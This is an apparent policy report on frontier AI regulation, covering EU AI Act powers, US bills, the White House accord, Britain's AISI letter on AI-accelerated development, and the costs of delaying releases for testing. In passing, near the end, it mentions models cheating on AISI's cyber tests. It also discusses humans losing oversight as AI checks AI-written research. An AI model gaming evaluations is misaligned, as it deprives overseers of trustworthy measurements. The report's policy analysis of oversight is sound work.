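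A developer might also move abroad to avoid approval. Governments can discourage this by applying the rules to every company that sells in their country, wherever it is based. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, wants Britain to consider "making transparency a condition of operating here", according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This approach works better for a large market than for a smaller one like Britain, where a developer could launch later. It also doesn't cover a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California.

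Some politicians don't think any test would be enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban AI that is, in Casar's words, "too powerful for humans to control".

### The law in Europe

The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties:

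- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model, or appoint experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it is investigating a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the source code.
- Article 93 lets it tell a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the developer doesn't have to wait for approval before release. It must notify the Commission about a model above the Act's threshold, and can then put the model on the market. Access is therefore compulsory, but the Commission is most likely to use its power to intervene after release.

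Four months is too short to judge how the Commission will use these powers. The best-known delays to frontier models in 2026 came from developers and the US government, not the EU.

### Proposals in the United States

Congress has passed no comparable law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy and ban developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part and handed over what the department requested. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach.

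Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft Great American AI Act includes incident reporting as well as the proposed $100 million a year for CAISI. The FRONTIER Act, another bill before Congress, would require independent third-party evaluation, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

Congress also has to decide whether a federal law should replace state laws. OpenAI wants the federal law to override state laws on the same frontier risks, while Amodei and the coalition want states to remain free to go further than the federal law. Khan warns that if Congress cancels the state rules before CAISI has working tests, neither the state nor the federal system will operate until those tests are ready. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois has required safety audits and California has created a process for validating AI auditors.

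The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to have internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee both. The controls have an advantage over a test just before launch because they cover training as well as release. But each company chooses its own auditor, and the accord says only that it may make sense "over time" to turn these steps into law.

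The politics could change soon. Democrats have joined calls for legislation and will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump has dismissed such calls, so he could still veto a bill.

### Proposals in Britain

The British government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by September 2026, when Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. On 12 October Narayan announced narrower amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to Infosecurity Magazine, they would cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, but the plans it describes do not include a right for AISI to see a model.

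The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report five weeks later. It lists ten gaps, including the lack of a legal power to get access to models, of controls on how companies train and use models internally, and of a power to stop a dangerous model. The government's next statement on the subject followed a warning from AISI.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Andy Burnham on 29 November to warn that developers were speeding up development by using AI to build their next models. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their conclusion that there is "no reliable evidence" current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems.

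Inc. Russia, a business news site, summarises the letter's evidence. Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. The average OpenAI researcher directs AI agents whose daily output equals nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. If agents produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check them, and a mistake those systems miss could affect the next generation of models.

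The letter is especially relevant to the timing of tests. Companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, starts using it in April to develop its successor, and plans to release it in August. If the law requires a test four weeks before release, the testers arrive in July, after three months of internal use. By then the model may have written much of the software that trains its successor. If the developer cancels the release, the law requires no test.

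Most existing schemes have this weakness. China's filing rules exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the public, and the American cyber review is about early access before release. Amodei's November proposals go further. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), they would require a risk assessment for internal training and use, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a highly capable new model can help improve later ones. Anthropic plans to try a wait of only 14 days, which may be enough for automated tests but not for a study with human participants.

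AISI's directors acknowledged the uncertainty. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures also come from the developers, who have reasons to advertise their models' productivity. AISI has to rely on such figures partly because outsiders have no right to check them.

AISI plans to respond with draft voluntary standards on monitoring frontier models, being open about automated research, and managing risks. It is due to publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December.

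Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) reports that Burnham told MPs to see the day as "the start of a new conversation about AI". He wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027, under which independent experts could check how developers manage risks. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that he will chair a new cabinet committee on AI, and that the Budget provided another £500 million for projects including testing frontier models and defending schools and hospitals from cyber attacks. He asked developers to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

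The statement did not promise a frontier AI bill. Voluntary standards are a reasonable first step because AISI can publish them within weeks, while a bill could take a year or more. But a developer that ignores the standards will face no penalty, and AISI still won't be able to verify what happens inside the company.

### What the choice depends on

The case for a power to delay depends on how often the tests are right. Suppose 5 of every 100 frontier models have a danger serious enough to warrant a delay. A test that catches four of the five and wrongly flags 10% of the other 95 will flag about 14 models, only four of them correctly. If each flag delays a release by 30 days, the public gets four useful delays and about ten unnecessary ones. That could be worthwhile if the danger is a large cyberattack, but the mistakes would do far more harm if each flag meant an outright ban.

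Tests are also more reliable for some risks than for others. A model that breaks into a realistic network has shown a dangerous skill, though testers need to check each success, as AISI's experience with cheating and the router error shows. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's progress in improving itself. It would therefore make sense to begin with a power to delay a model's release because of its cyber abilities, and to require only access and disclosure for risks that are harder to measure.

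Supporters of voluntary access also have to assume that companies' goodwill lasts. The White House's request in September interrupted British access, and a British law would not have prevented that. At home, goodwill depends on competition. Anthropic became a listed company in November, so its outside shareholders now bear part of the cost of any delay. Amodei himself argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". Companies may also be unable to agree on a common delay, since plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits accusing them of coordinating to slow development.

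The most disputed point is how much harm a delay would do. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" given that American developers rarely lead one another by more than a few months. A law that delayed all American developers equally would affect their ranking less. But it would not delay Chinese developers, and Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules.

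AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills. If every closed model came out 60 to 90 days later and open-weight developers kept their pace, the delay would use up roughly 30% to 75% of that lead. This probably overstates the loss, because some open-weight developers train on the outputs of released American models and would have to wait for those as well. A delay of two or three weeks for a specific, serious finding would use up much less of the lead, and OpenAI repaired the flaws in ChatGPT Agent faster than that.
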